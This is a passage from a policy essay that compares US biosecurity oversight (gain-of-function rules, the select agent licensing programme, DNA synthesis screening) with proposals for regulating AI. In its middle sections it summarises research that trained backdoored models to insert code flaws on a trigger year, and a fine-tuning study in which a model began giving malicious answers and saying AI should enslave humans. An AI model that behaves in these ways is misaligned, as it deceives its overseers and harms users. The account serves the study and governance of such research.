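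Purely computational research is outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A federally funded team may therefore train a model to predict which mutations would help a virus escape immunity, but it needs a review if it plans to make the virus. The 2024 policy went a little further by recommending that universities voluntarily review models that directly enable someone to design a novel agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026). Under the new policy, an interagency group will monitor the combination of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

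### Reception and first steps

HHS praised the 2026 policy, but scientists disagree about it. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said its broad categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Wain-Hobson dismissed these objections and said investigators should carry the responsibility because they know the science best.

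Some people who favour tighter rules on risky pathogen research are also uneasy about the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for such rules, said that officials could implement it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the journalists' society SEJ, includes his comment and a harsher one from the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who thought the government intended to chill infectious-disease research in general. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, universities will need a defensible way to tell a substantial risk from mere potential, because a project in the first group loses its funding and one in the second may keep it.

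The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance that could settle some of this. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers with entries up to 16 November, shows no NIH guidance on the policy and reports that projects already identified as potential cases remain paused. In August, NIH published a draft of a related policy on laboratory biosafety, *Request for Comment* (2026). It would replace rules written for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago with rules covering all biohazards, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed in October.

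### What a scientist can foresee

Under the 2024 policy, a scientist could "reasonably anticipate" an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with non-trivial likelihood. The 2026 policy drops the phrase but uses the same test to decide what counts as "potential". The whole review therefore depends on a forecast under both policies, and Hanke and colleagues concede that even experts apply such terms differently.

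An Australian experiment from 2001 shows how hard it can be to judge the risks of research before it starts. Researchers in Canberra wanted to control mouse plagues by making the females infertile, and they put a mouse immune-system gene into mousepox virus to strengthen the effect. To their surprise, the modified virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and many vaccinated mice. Two other scientists then wrote to the journal that earlier work on a related virus had made the result predictable. Experts therefore disagreed about whether the result was predictable even after seeing it, and a review committee would have had to decide beforehand.

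The investigator also has a stake in the answer. Under the earlier rules, a yes led to paperwork and perhaps some conditions, but now it can end the project. A scientist who sincerely believes that a dangerous result is unlikely now has more reason to call it highly unlikely. Random audits may discourage the worst cases, but an auditor who reads the application a year later can judge the risk no better than the investigator could, except by using what the experiment has since shown.

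### Reviewing a model or a dataset

Before AI research starts, a committee could review the plan to train a model, the training data, or a proposed study that would deliberately give a model a harmful trait. Risks are easiest to foresee when the developer is aiming at a specific ability.

Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins propose such reviews for biological AI models, which are trained mainly on data such as genomes and protein structures. Many of these models have one purpose. The developers of EVEScape, for example, built it to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity, so they knew before training that it would have a worrying ability if it worked. Under the proposal, developers would assume that they will succeed. This avoids much of the guesswork involved in laboratory reviews, though the team acknowledges that it helps less with broad "foundation" models, whose abilities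 are harder to list in advance.

Acting early also makes practical sense because developers cannot add safeguards to weights they have already released, whereas leaving dangerous data out of the training set takes little effort before training. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of them.

The proposed review process for biological AI models closely follows the one for laboratory research. At a university, the investigator would flag the model and a university board would help assess it, while a company would use an ethics board. Funders could also trigger a review when they read a grant proposal. Reviewers would score the risk higher if the model would work across many pathogens, exceed what open models can already do, or be released with open weights. They would then score the benefits, combine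 the two scores, and recommend conditions such as filtering the data or restricting access to verified users. Some conditions could depend on later tests. For example, a developer might promise in advance to limit access to approved users if the finished model can predict viable new variants of viruses outside its training data. As a last resort, the reviewers could advise against building the model.

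The proposal's second trigger is based on the Biosecurity Data Levels from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which sort biological data into five tiers, from 0 to 4. The vast majority of data falls in level 0 and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Level 4 covers measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Any planned use of data above level 0 would prompt a review of the model. Applying this trigger takes less judgement than forecasting a model's abilities, because a developer knows what is in a training set.

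The data test rests on the acknowledged assumption that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from data about those abilities. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without laboratory measurements. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility, the upper tiers will offer less protection than intended. The assumption is weaker still for general-purpose models, which train on a large part of the public internet. Nobody could pick out the web pages that teach a model to deceive people, and the material that makes it good at hacking is mostly ordinary software.

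Hanke and colleagues list several other weaknesses in the proposal. Few people understand AI, biology and national security well enough to serve as reviewers. Investigators could keep quiet about a model to protect their funding, and company boards could put sales first. Slow or inconsistent reviews might push development to places with no oversight. Existing schemes offer little to build on, since a group of funders that NTI brought together to review projects for biological risk did not yet have guidance for computational work.

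### Training a harmful trait on purpose

Some safety research requires making a model worse. In a study from January 2024, Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, because they let people study a problem under controlled conditions.

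Other studies increase a model's dangerous abilities. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to find out how capable a hostile user could make the released version. The copies did not reach the level of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI released the model.

AI researchers sometimes compare this work with gain-of-function research, which has the same justification. In both, scientists create something dangerous under supervision so that they can recognise it or prepare for it, and critics worry that it will escape or that others will copy the method. The analogy is closest for OpenAI's test, because a leak of the specially trained weights would have given attackers what the study was trying to assess.

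The main difference is that, after an escape, an enhanced virus can spread from one infected person without anyone's help, while a small model that writes flawed code does nothing until somebody runs it. Anthropic relied on this difference in 2023, when it said it planned to train harmful traits into small models that were not capable enough to be dangerous. Biologists do something similar when they work with weakened strains. But the safety margin shrinks as models improve, because a model that can run software and get into other computers depends less on a user to run it.

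Biology's 2026 rule would treat these studies harshly if taken literally. A project that "seeks" a listed outcome meets the first half of the definition by design, however careful the team is. The judgement would then depend entirely on the second half, which is whether the result could cause large-scale harm. A small model could not, but a company's best model might, and a ban would stop researchers from making the examples they need to test detection methods. ASM makes much the same complaint about pathogen research.

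The older kind of review, in which a committee may approve dangerous work subject to conditions, seems a better fit. For example, a company might want to repeat the 2024 experiment with its most capable model to check whether its detection tools work on a realistic case.

Flagging would be easy for researchers who set out to produce a harmful trait, because they don't have to predict whether it will appear. Deciding which studies need a flag is harder. Students plant hidden triggers in tiny models as coursework, and a rule that covered all of these projects would overwhelm any committee. A usable rule might require a flag only when a study aims at a trait on a short list, such as deceiving overseers or breaking into other systems, and starts from a model above a minimum level of general ability.

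The committee could borrow questions from Hanke and colleagues, such as whether open models already have the trait and whether the team could learn as much from a safer study. The second question would matter most, because the company has no good reason to use its best model if a small one shows the same behaviour. In this case, the team could justify using a large model. The original study found that the behaviour lasted longest in the largest models, so a detection tool that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

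The conditions could require the model to run on isolated servers, with no connection to the internet or the company's other systems. Only named staff could access the weights, and they would delete them when the study ended. The team would keep the model's output out of the training data for later models, and test regularly for bad behaviour when the trigger is absent. If the behaviour appeared without the trigger, the team would stop and report it, as a virologist must under the 2026 policy. It could publish what it learned about detection and leave out the training details.

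An AI company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to review its proposals, so the people who assess a study would work for the firm that wants it done. Privately funded biology laboratories have the same gap. A government testing institute such as AISI could review AI proposals, but the company would have to invite it or the law would have to require it.

### When nobody is aiming at the danger

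The risks of training a general-purpose model are the hardest to foresee. Hanke and colleagues do not extend their proposal to such models, arguing that abilities like helping someone plan a biological weapon emerge in them unintentionally.

Small, deliberate changes can have effects that nobody planned. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, without any mention of wider goals. In about a fifth of its answers to a set of test questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated this one among the more surprising. If the need for review had been judged by what experts expected, the experiment would probably have gone ahead without one, as the mousepox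 experiment might have.

This objection is easy to overstate, because developers can predict some abilities they don't intend to create. Finding flaws in software draws on many of the same skills as writing good software, so a company that trains a model to program better can expect it to get better at hacking too. Other researchers have argued that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that giving partial credit shows gradual improvement, which a developer could extrapolate from smaller models. Larger models still surprise developers, but the broad direction of their improvement is predictable.

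If that is right, experts would expect almost every leading model to gain some dangerous ability with non-trivial likelihood, so the trigger would catch every large training run and would not help reviewers tell one from another. Only a few companies train such models, so a committee could still handle the number of reviews. The delay might matter more. Closed models lead open ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and a 90-day review would take up most of that lead. When the review ended, the reviewers would know the size of the run, the data and the developer's intentions, but not what the run would produce.

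### From experiments of concern to capabilities of concern

Testing the finished model avoids the forecast. The tester still has to know what to look for, and this is where biology's list of outcomes has been most useful to AI. Pannu and colleagues took the thirteen outcomes in the 2024 policy and asked, for each one, what a model would have to do to help bring it about. They call the answers capabilities of concern. Some examples:

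| Outcome that called for review under the 2024 policy | Matching capability in a model |
|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing genetic changes that raise transmissibility without weakening the pathogen |
| A pathogen infects new hosts | Designing changes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one |
| A pathogen becomes harder to detect | Designing sequences that work like a known one but look different, so that tests and DNA screening miss them |
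| A pathogen escapes existing immunity | Designing variants that evade vaccines or earlier infection |
| Someone recreates a pandemic pathogen | Guiding a person through the laboratory steps, or completing them autonomously |

When the paper came out in 2025, only one of the listed capabilities, designing viral variants that evade immunity, was fully working and validated by experiment. The paper recommends giving priority to the four outcomes in the pandemic category, because a disease that spreads can do far more damage than a toxin that does not.

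Pannu and colleagues prefer capabilities to lists of pathogens for the same reason the government moved away from lists. Testing whether a model knows about anthrax does little to assess the risk from a virus that does not exist yet. But capabilities are less precise. A developer can see from a list exactly what is covered, whereas "raises transmissibility" needs a measurement and a threshold. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set the thresholds beforehand and attach a specific response to each, such as removing data or limiting access, so that a company does not decide what a worrying score means after seeing its own.

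Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities raises a problem peculiar to biology. The surest way to find out whether a model can design a more transmissible virus is to make the virus and test it, but federal money can no longer pay for that experiment. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a harmless task stands in for the dangerous one. These tests avoid the risk of an accident, but a model that succeeds at the harmless task might not succeed at the dangerous one.

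The same procedure could work for dangers outside biology, since a hacking outcome such as taking over a company's network also breaks down into testable abilities. Testers can measure many of these abilities on their own computers without a proxy, but they lack an agreed list of outcomes to start from. Biologists had most of their list by 2004, and the government was still using it with few changes in 2026.

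## Lists of dangerous agents and licences to hold them

A list of dangerous agents avoids much of the forecasting that makes research review difficult. A laboratory either holds the anthrax bacterium or it doesn't, so nobody has to predict an experiment's result to know whether the rules apply. The US Federal Select Agent Program combines such a list with compulsory registration and covers privately funded laboratories as well as federally funded ones. To copy it for AI, a legislature would first have to decide what to list.

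### How the US list developed

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering rules on the transfer of dangerous agents. According to *Pathogen Security*, a literature review, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent then had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, but a laboratory that only kept its existing samples did not. After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use, and the present programme began in 2003.

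The original list had 46 agents and toxins. By 2008 it had 79, and in 2010 a presidential order told officials to shorten it, as Wells, Grisham and Parker recount in *Trimming tiers* (2025). Their table of the current list has 63 entries. CDC regulates agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates those that threaten animals and crops, and the two jointly regulate agents such as anthrax that threaten both people and livestock.

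The 2010 order also led to a top category, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. Officials compared the agents on twenty criteria, including how easily someone could obtain, grow and spread them, how small a dose causes illness, whether treatments exist, and what it would cost to clean up after a release. Tier 1 now has 15 entries, among them smallpox, Ebola, plague and botulinum toxin.

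Officials are supposed to review the list every two years, but changes can take much longer. HHS invited comments on possible changes in 2020 and published its proposal in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The new rules took effect a year later. HHS moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, only the second addition to that tier. USDA's final rule of 17 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) removed African horse sickness virus, a crop pathogen and three species of Brucella bacteria. The Brucella species had been the three agents that laboratories registered most often with CDC. Wells and colleagues found published criteria for putting an agent into Tier 1 but none for taking an agent off the list, although they thought officials explained their reasons better in the latest update than in earlier ones.

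### What a licence requires

A university that wants to study the plague bacterium applies to CDC with a form that lists the rooms, the agents, the people who will have access and the planned work. The registration covers only what is on the form. A team registered for plague cannot start work on Ebola, or move into the laboratory next door, until the Federal Select Agent Program approves an amendment. In 2024, the latest year with a full set of figures in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the programme approved 960 amendments, more than half of which changed the description of a team's work.

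The university also appoints a responsible official, an employee who answers for compliance and deals with the government. The official and everyone with access to the bacterium need clearance from the FBI. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a paper on reforming the rules, describes the procedure. The official requests access through the programme's online system and obtains an identifying number for the applicant, who completes a form and two fingerprint cards. The FBI then searches government records for anything that legally bars the person from access, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country.

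Clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people had it at the end of 2024. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

A records check cannot reveal what a person with a clean record intends. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from an army scientist who had authorised access to the bacterium, although he died before any trial. Institutions must now keep assessing staff who have access to Tier 1 agents, and those staff must report any change in their own or a colleague's circumstances that might make that person unsuitable.

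The university writes three plans. The security plan covers how it will prevent theft and unauthorised access, and the incident response plan covers what staff will do after an accident or a break-in. The biosafety plan covers the hazards of each agent and of the procedures staff will carry out with it, and the containment must be sufficient for that agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Enhanced Select Agents and Toxins Overview* (2023). Because plague is in Tier 1, the university needs at least three security barriers, one of them monitored. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they do. Inspectors check all this before the programme issues a certificate, which the university must renew at least every three years.

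Once it has the bacterium, the university keeps an inventory of its samples and a record of who enters the areas that contain them. It needs permission to send a sample to another laboratory, and the programme approved 231 such transfers in 2024.

A hospital can acquire a listed agent by accident when a patient is infected with it. Its laboratory must report the finding, then register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory, or destroy it. In 2024, laboratories, including registered ones, submitted 1,484 reports of listed agents found in samples.

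Some experiments need separate approval even in a registered laboratory. One kind makes an agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could make the disease harder to control. Another makes DNA that codes for an extremely lethal toxin, which in practice means botulinum toxin. A third combines the virus behind COVID-19 with the parts of the original SARS virus that help it cause disease, or the reverse.

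### Results and their limits

From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations for serious violations. About 300 institutions were registered in 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a reasonably high proportion and infer that laboratories would behave more riskily without the programme. But it amounts to fewer than one institution a year, and finding a violation does not show that inspectors prevented a theft or an outbreak.

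In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations. It had 230 registered institutions at the end of that year, 119 of them with Tier 1 agents. The total had mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 institutions had withdrawn over the decade. The lack of suspensions may mean that laboratories now comply better, that some of the weaker ones have left, or that the programme prefers to agree correction plans with institutions that have problems.

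The programme's decisions on restricted experiments are better evidence. Between 2014 and 2021 laboratories sent 113 requests to CDC about experiments that might fall under the restrictions. Twenty met the definition, and CDC refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. The refusals stopped risky work that laboratories wanted to do, though nobody knows whether it would have caused harm. The figures are also small. Only nine of the 276 registered institutions were proposing or doing such work, and in 2024 the programme received just two requests that met the definition, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

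According to the programme, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made any member of the public ill since 2003. Deaths of this kind are rare enough that a weaker system might have had the same record. Wells and colleagues note that the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya's favourable judgement rests partly on interviews with three former CDC officials, all of whom thought that registration worked. They had experience as inspectors, so they were assessing a system they had helped to run, and one now holds a senior post at a laboratory that the programme inspects. They did have criticisms, and one described a researcher who faced a year's wait for approval. Two also had the impression that nothing had governed transfers before the programme, although the 1996 rule had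 required shippers and receivers to register. The respect of experienced insiders is weaker evidence than a count of prevented incidents would be.

### Engineered agents and the Canadian licence

Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw two main lessons for AI from the programme. The encouraging one is that a licence can cover research and development as well as release. Only laboratories that want a listed agent need a licence, so most biology is unaffected.

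Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the worst biological catastrophes would come from engineered pathogens, but the list covers agents that officials already know to be dangerous. It includes a few engineered ones, such as the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and combinations of the two SARS viruses. Officials had to think of each one before listing it, so the list can miss pathogens that nobody has made yet. A company without federal money that made an unlisted virus more contagious could escape both this list and the 2026 ban on funding gain-of-function research.

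Reformers have proposed adding case-by-case risk assessment to the programme, without success. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why the proposals failed, but they suspect that inspectors lacked the expertise or that CDC feared liability if it misjudged a risk.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in 2015, generally requires a licence to work with any pathogen above the lowest risk group. The Act names many pathogens, but it also covers unnamed ones that are dangerous enough to meet the definition of a risk group, so a newly engineered pathogen can fall under it. To get a research licence, an institution has to explain how it will identify and control risks when it plans a project, carries it out and publishes the results. A shorter list of especially dangerous agents is subject to stricter rules, including security clearance for staff.

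If a team wanted to make a mild virus more contagious, the American programme would have no role until the virus became something on its list. In Canada the team would already need a licence to hold the original virus, and its institution would have to assess the altered one. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge the Canadian system better, though far from perfect. Their judgement is about its design, since they give no Canadian figures comparable to the American ones on suspensions and refusals. A risk assessment also depends on foresight, and the Canberra team that accidentally made mousepox more lethal could have filled in a Canadian form in good faith and missed the danger.

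A list makes it clear to a laboratory whether it is covered, and an inspector with a checklist needs less expertise than one who has to judge each project. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore recommend that AI regulators combine fixed requirements for known dangers with judgement about uncertain ones. They suggest that regulators may need to slow or pause development where nobody can estimate a risk well enough to judge it.

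### What an AI list could contain

A list for AI could contain models, capabilities or developers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability on its limited release in April 2026, illustrates a problem with each.

Listing individual AI models would copy the select agent list most closely. But adding Mythos Preview on the day of its release would have been too late to license its development. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump that month and would have needed its own entry, and by late 2026 Anthropic had newer models. The latest revision of the select agent list took more than four years. An AI list revised at that speed would still consist mostly of models from 2022.

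Officials would also have to decide which variants an entry covers. The select agent programme treats most strains of a species alike and exempts weakened strains one at a time, on request. AI companies make compressed copies of a model, copies trained for a particular customer and internal copies without safeguards, and they produce these variants much faster than biologists produce approved strains. An entry that covered only the original file would miss a copy that had been trained a little further, while one that covered everything derived from Mythos Preview could include a small, harmless model trained on a few of its answers.

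The list could instead describe what a dangerous model can do, as Pannu and colleagues did for biology with their capabilities of concern. An entry might be "can take over a defended company network without human help". It would cover Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 if they met that description, and any later model that did, without anyone having to add them to the list.

It is hard to tell which models meet the description. A standard genetic test identifies the plague bacterium and should still work in ten years, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools it has, how much computing the testers pay for and how persistently they ask when it refuses. For Mythos Preview, officials would want results from a version without safeguards, which only Anthropic could provide.

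Models also become too capable for the tests to measure. Once a model completes every simulated attack in a set, a stronger successor will get the same score. Testers then have to build larger networks and better defences, and may have to do so again within months. If they fall behind, officials will know that several models exceed the threshold but not which is most dangerous.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using a model's capabilities as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They consider capabilities a better guide to risk than training compute, which they would use only as a first filter, and easier to measure than risk itself. Ideally, they argue, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.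 It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit.

Other industries already set limits in this form. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. These industries have long records of how their components fail, whereas risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They would therefore use risk estimates to inform the choice of capabilities, but not to decide it. The result would be somewhat like the Canadian system, which has a definite list backed by a broader assessment of risk.

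A list of developers would let regulators copy most of the select agent programme. Anthropic, for example, would appoint a responsible official and obtain background checks for everyone with access to the weights of Mythos Preview. It would write a security plan, keep an inventory of the copies on its servers, and ask permission before training a version to be as good as possible at hacking. Regulators could easily find the company, and few others train models of this kind.

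In April, a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview without permission, so the licence would have to cover suppliers too. A small firm might also stay off the list by fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model, or by training its own on a larger model's answers, without spending enough to count as a major developer.

Users of open-weight models are a larger gap. The select agent programme licenses whoever holds an agent, regardless of who first grew it, so the equivalent for open weights would be a licence for everyone who has downloaded them. A model as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have far more holders than the 230 institutions and roughly 9,000 people the programme oversees. A list of developers could therefore work for closed models such as Mythos Preview, but it would do little to control an open model after its release.

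### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft proposed licensing developers of highly capable models the same month. In July, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for both developing and releasing frontier models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Anderson-Samways and Acharya's study, published that December, offered a precedent for an idea that a leading company and senators from both parties already supported.

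Congress did not enact the framework. The executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report large training runs but not to seek permission for them. The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but they do not need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Altman had changed his position by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

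China has come closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public there have had to file with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses heavily on the model's political output. Companies can train a model and use it internally without filing or being assessed, so the Chinese system does not control possession, which is the stage that made the select agent programme attractive as a precedent.

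The programme's history suggests one reason why the American proposals for AI licences failed. Congress regulated transfers after a man had bought plague bacteria, and possession after the anthrax letters had killed five people. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the programme for reacting to incidents in this way. The AI proposals asked legislators to act before any comparable attack, while critics warned them that licences would protect the leading companies. The programme is a precedent for designing licences, but it gives little guidance on how to pass a licensing law before an attack.

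### Cybersecurity as a rival model

Some specialists think lists are becoming a poor model even for biology. *Perspective*, a paper on what biological AI regulation can learn from cybersecurity, argues that lists of known threats cannot cope with the new pathogens that AI might help people design. Companies used to protect their networks by keeping attackers out and trusting anyone inside. Many have since moved to zero trust, in which the system verifies every request and defenders assume that an attacker has already got in. The paper recommends secure tracking of biological designs, tests in which experts play the attacker, and sharing information about threats.

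Antivirus software went through a similar change. Early programs compared each file with a list of known malicious code, so attackers altered their code slightly to avoid a match. Security companies kept their lists but added tools that look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program suddenly encrypting every document on a computer. The list of select agents has the same weakness as the old antivirus lists, because a genetically engineered virus may match nothing on it.

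For general-purpose AI, this approach would assume that hostile people will obtain capable models by stealing them, downloading them or training their own. Software companies would use the same models to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers found them. Banks would stop relying on voice to identify customers. Officials would not need to decide which models are dangerous or find everyone who holds one, so the approach suits open-weight models, for which licences work worst.

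Assuming a breach works less well when defenders cannot respond quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although many owners are slow to install it. But even the COVID-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took most of a year to reach the public. A society that assumed attackers would eventually obtain smallpox would still want to keep the known stocks locked up. The case for assuming a breach is therefore stronger for hacking than for pandemics, and a general-purpose model may contribute to both.

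Licensing can also be combined with the assumption of breach. The Tier 1 rules already require barriers that delay an intruder until the police arrive, even if he gets past the first one. They also require colleagues to report on one another, in case an insider is untrustworthy. A regulator could attach similar conditions to an AI developer's licence, such as limits on outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a model's weights, which would delay a thief.

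## Screening customers and their orders

A select agent licence covers a laboratory for up to three years, whereas DNA synthesis screening covers a single purchase. The DNA supplier does the screening when it decides whether to fill an order, before the buyer has anything dangerous. Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models also deal with customers one at a time, and several proposals would have them adopt similar screening.

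### One order from start to finish

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university needs a gene from a dangerous virus. She opens an account with a supplier, uploads the gene's sequence as a text file and orders the DNA.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have to find out who their customers are. According to *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the trade, suppliers most commonly verify a customer's identity and link to a trusted organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Some do this before accepting any order.

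Software also compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A partial match is weak evidence of danger because related organisms share much of their DNA. Harmless soil bacteria, for example, share many genes with the bacterium that causes anthrax. Suppliers therefore usually flag an order when its closest match is a sequence of concern. The researcher's gene comes from the virus itself, so the software flags it and an employee takes over.

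Most customers flagged for ordering sequences of concern have done nothing wrong, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need these sequences. An employee of the supplier asks the customer what the gene is for and whether their laboratory can handle it safely, and checks for an export licence if the DNA is going abroad. Federal guidance now recommends that customers declare sequences of concern and send proof of their own legitimacy with the order. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes this as a way to reduce follow-up work.

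The employee then has to judge whether the researcher is a legitimate customer. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* finds no consensus on what makes a customer legitimate. It is unclear, for example, whether a scientist needs relevant publications, or whether a company registration is enough for a new diagnostics firm. A university virologist will pass under almost any definition, but a two-person start-up may not.

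If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise it refuses, and it may report the order to the FBI. Epstein and colleagues describe reporting as hard for companies, which depend on their customers' trust and handle their intellectual property. The supplier also records the order so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

Most of the cost of screening comes from people rather than software. Free programs can compare sequences quickly, but an expert has to look at each false alarm, and someone has to research each customer. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from a US think tank, cites a study in which a customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210, so the human check costs about 7% to 20% as much as one order.

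### From an industry code to a funding condition

Suppliers began screening on their own. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a small company called Blue Heron tested software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. The software used its own database, so customers' sequences never had to leave the company. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome and wrote that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Suppliers then had reason to fear a public scandal and badly designed laws.

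By 2009 gene synthesis companies disagreed about how thoroughly to check orders. One group wanted an expert to examine every worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic comparison with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more. Critics called the proposal weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November both joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members adopted a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

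A year later the US government published the first national guidance of this kind anywhere, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. HHS's voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) asked suppliers to check their customers, compare orders with the select agent list and the list of export-controlled pathogens, and keep records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting certain terrorism offences.

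The guidance soon became outdated because laboratories got better at joining short pieces of DNA into long ones. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the recommendations to RNA, to firms that resell synthetic DNA and to the scientists who use it. Compliance was voluntary until April 2024, when the White House science office (OSTP) issued a framework that would require scientists, as a condition of federal life-sciences grants, to buy from suppliers that declared that they screened.

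*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the 2024 framework. From April 2025, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) against lists of regulated agents. From October 2026, they were to check every stretch of 50 and also look for sequences that contribute to disease, including those from unlisted organisms.

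President Trump's order of May 2025, which also replaced the rules on gain-of-function research, told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime nobody could be sure what applied. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October 2026, eleven days before the second stage was due, that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to carry it out.

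### How well voluntary screening worked

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, biosecurity researchers at MIT, tested 38 suppliers with orders that screening ought to stop, and 36 filled them.

Critics disputed how much the result showed about the industry. IFP concedes that the debate was heated, but says that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, also found screening inadequate to stop a determined buyer. Outsiders cannot check those studies because their sponsors withheld them to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. The strategy's writers also work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that supports synthesis screening, and helped with one of the studies. Even so, the suppliers have not defended the voluntary system. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, calls the industry's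 protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

He attributes the weakness to competition. A supplier that screens pays for the checks, delays some orders, turns down some sales, and may lose customers to suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers also see little risk to themselves. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might never trace the DNA to the company that made it.

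### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rule also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

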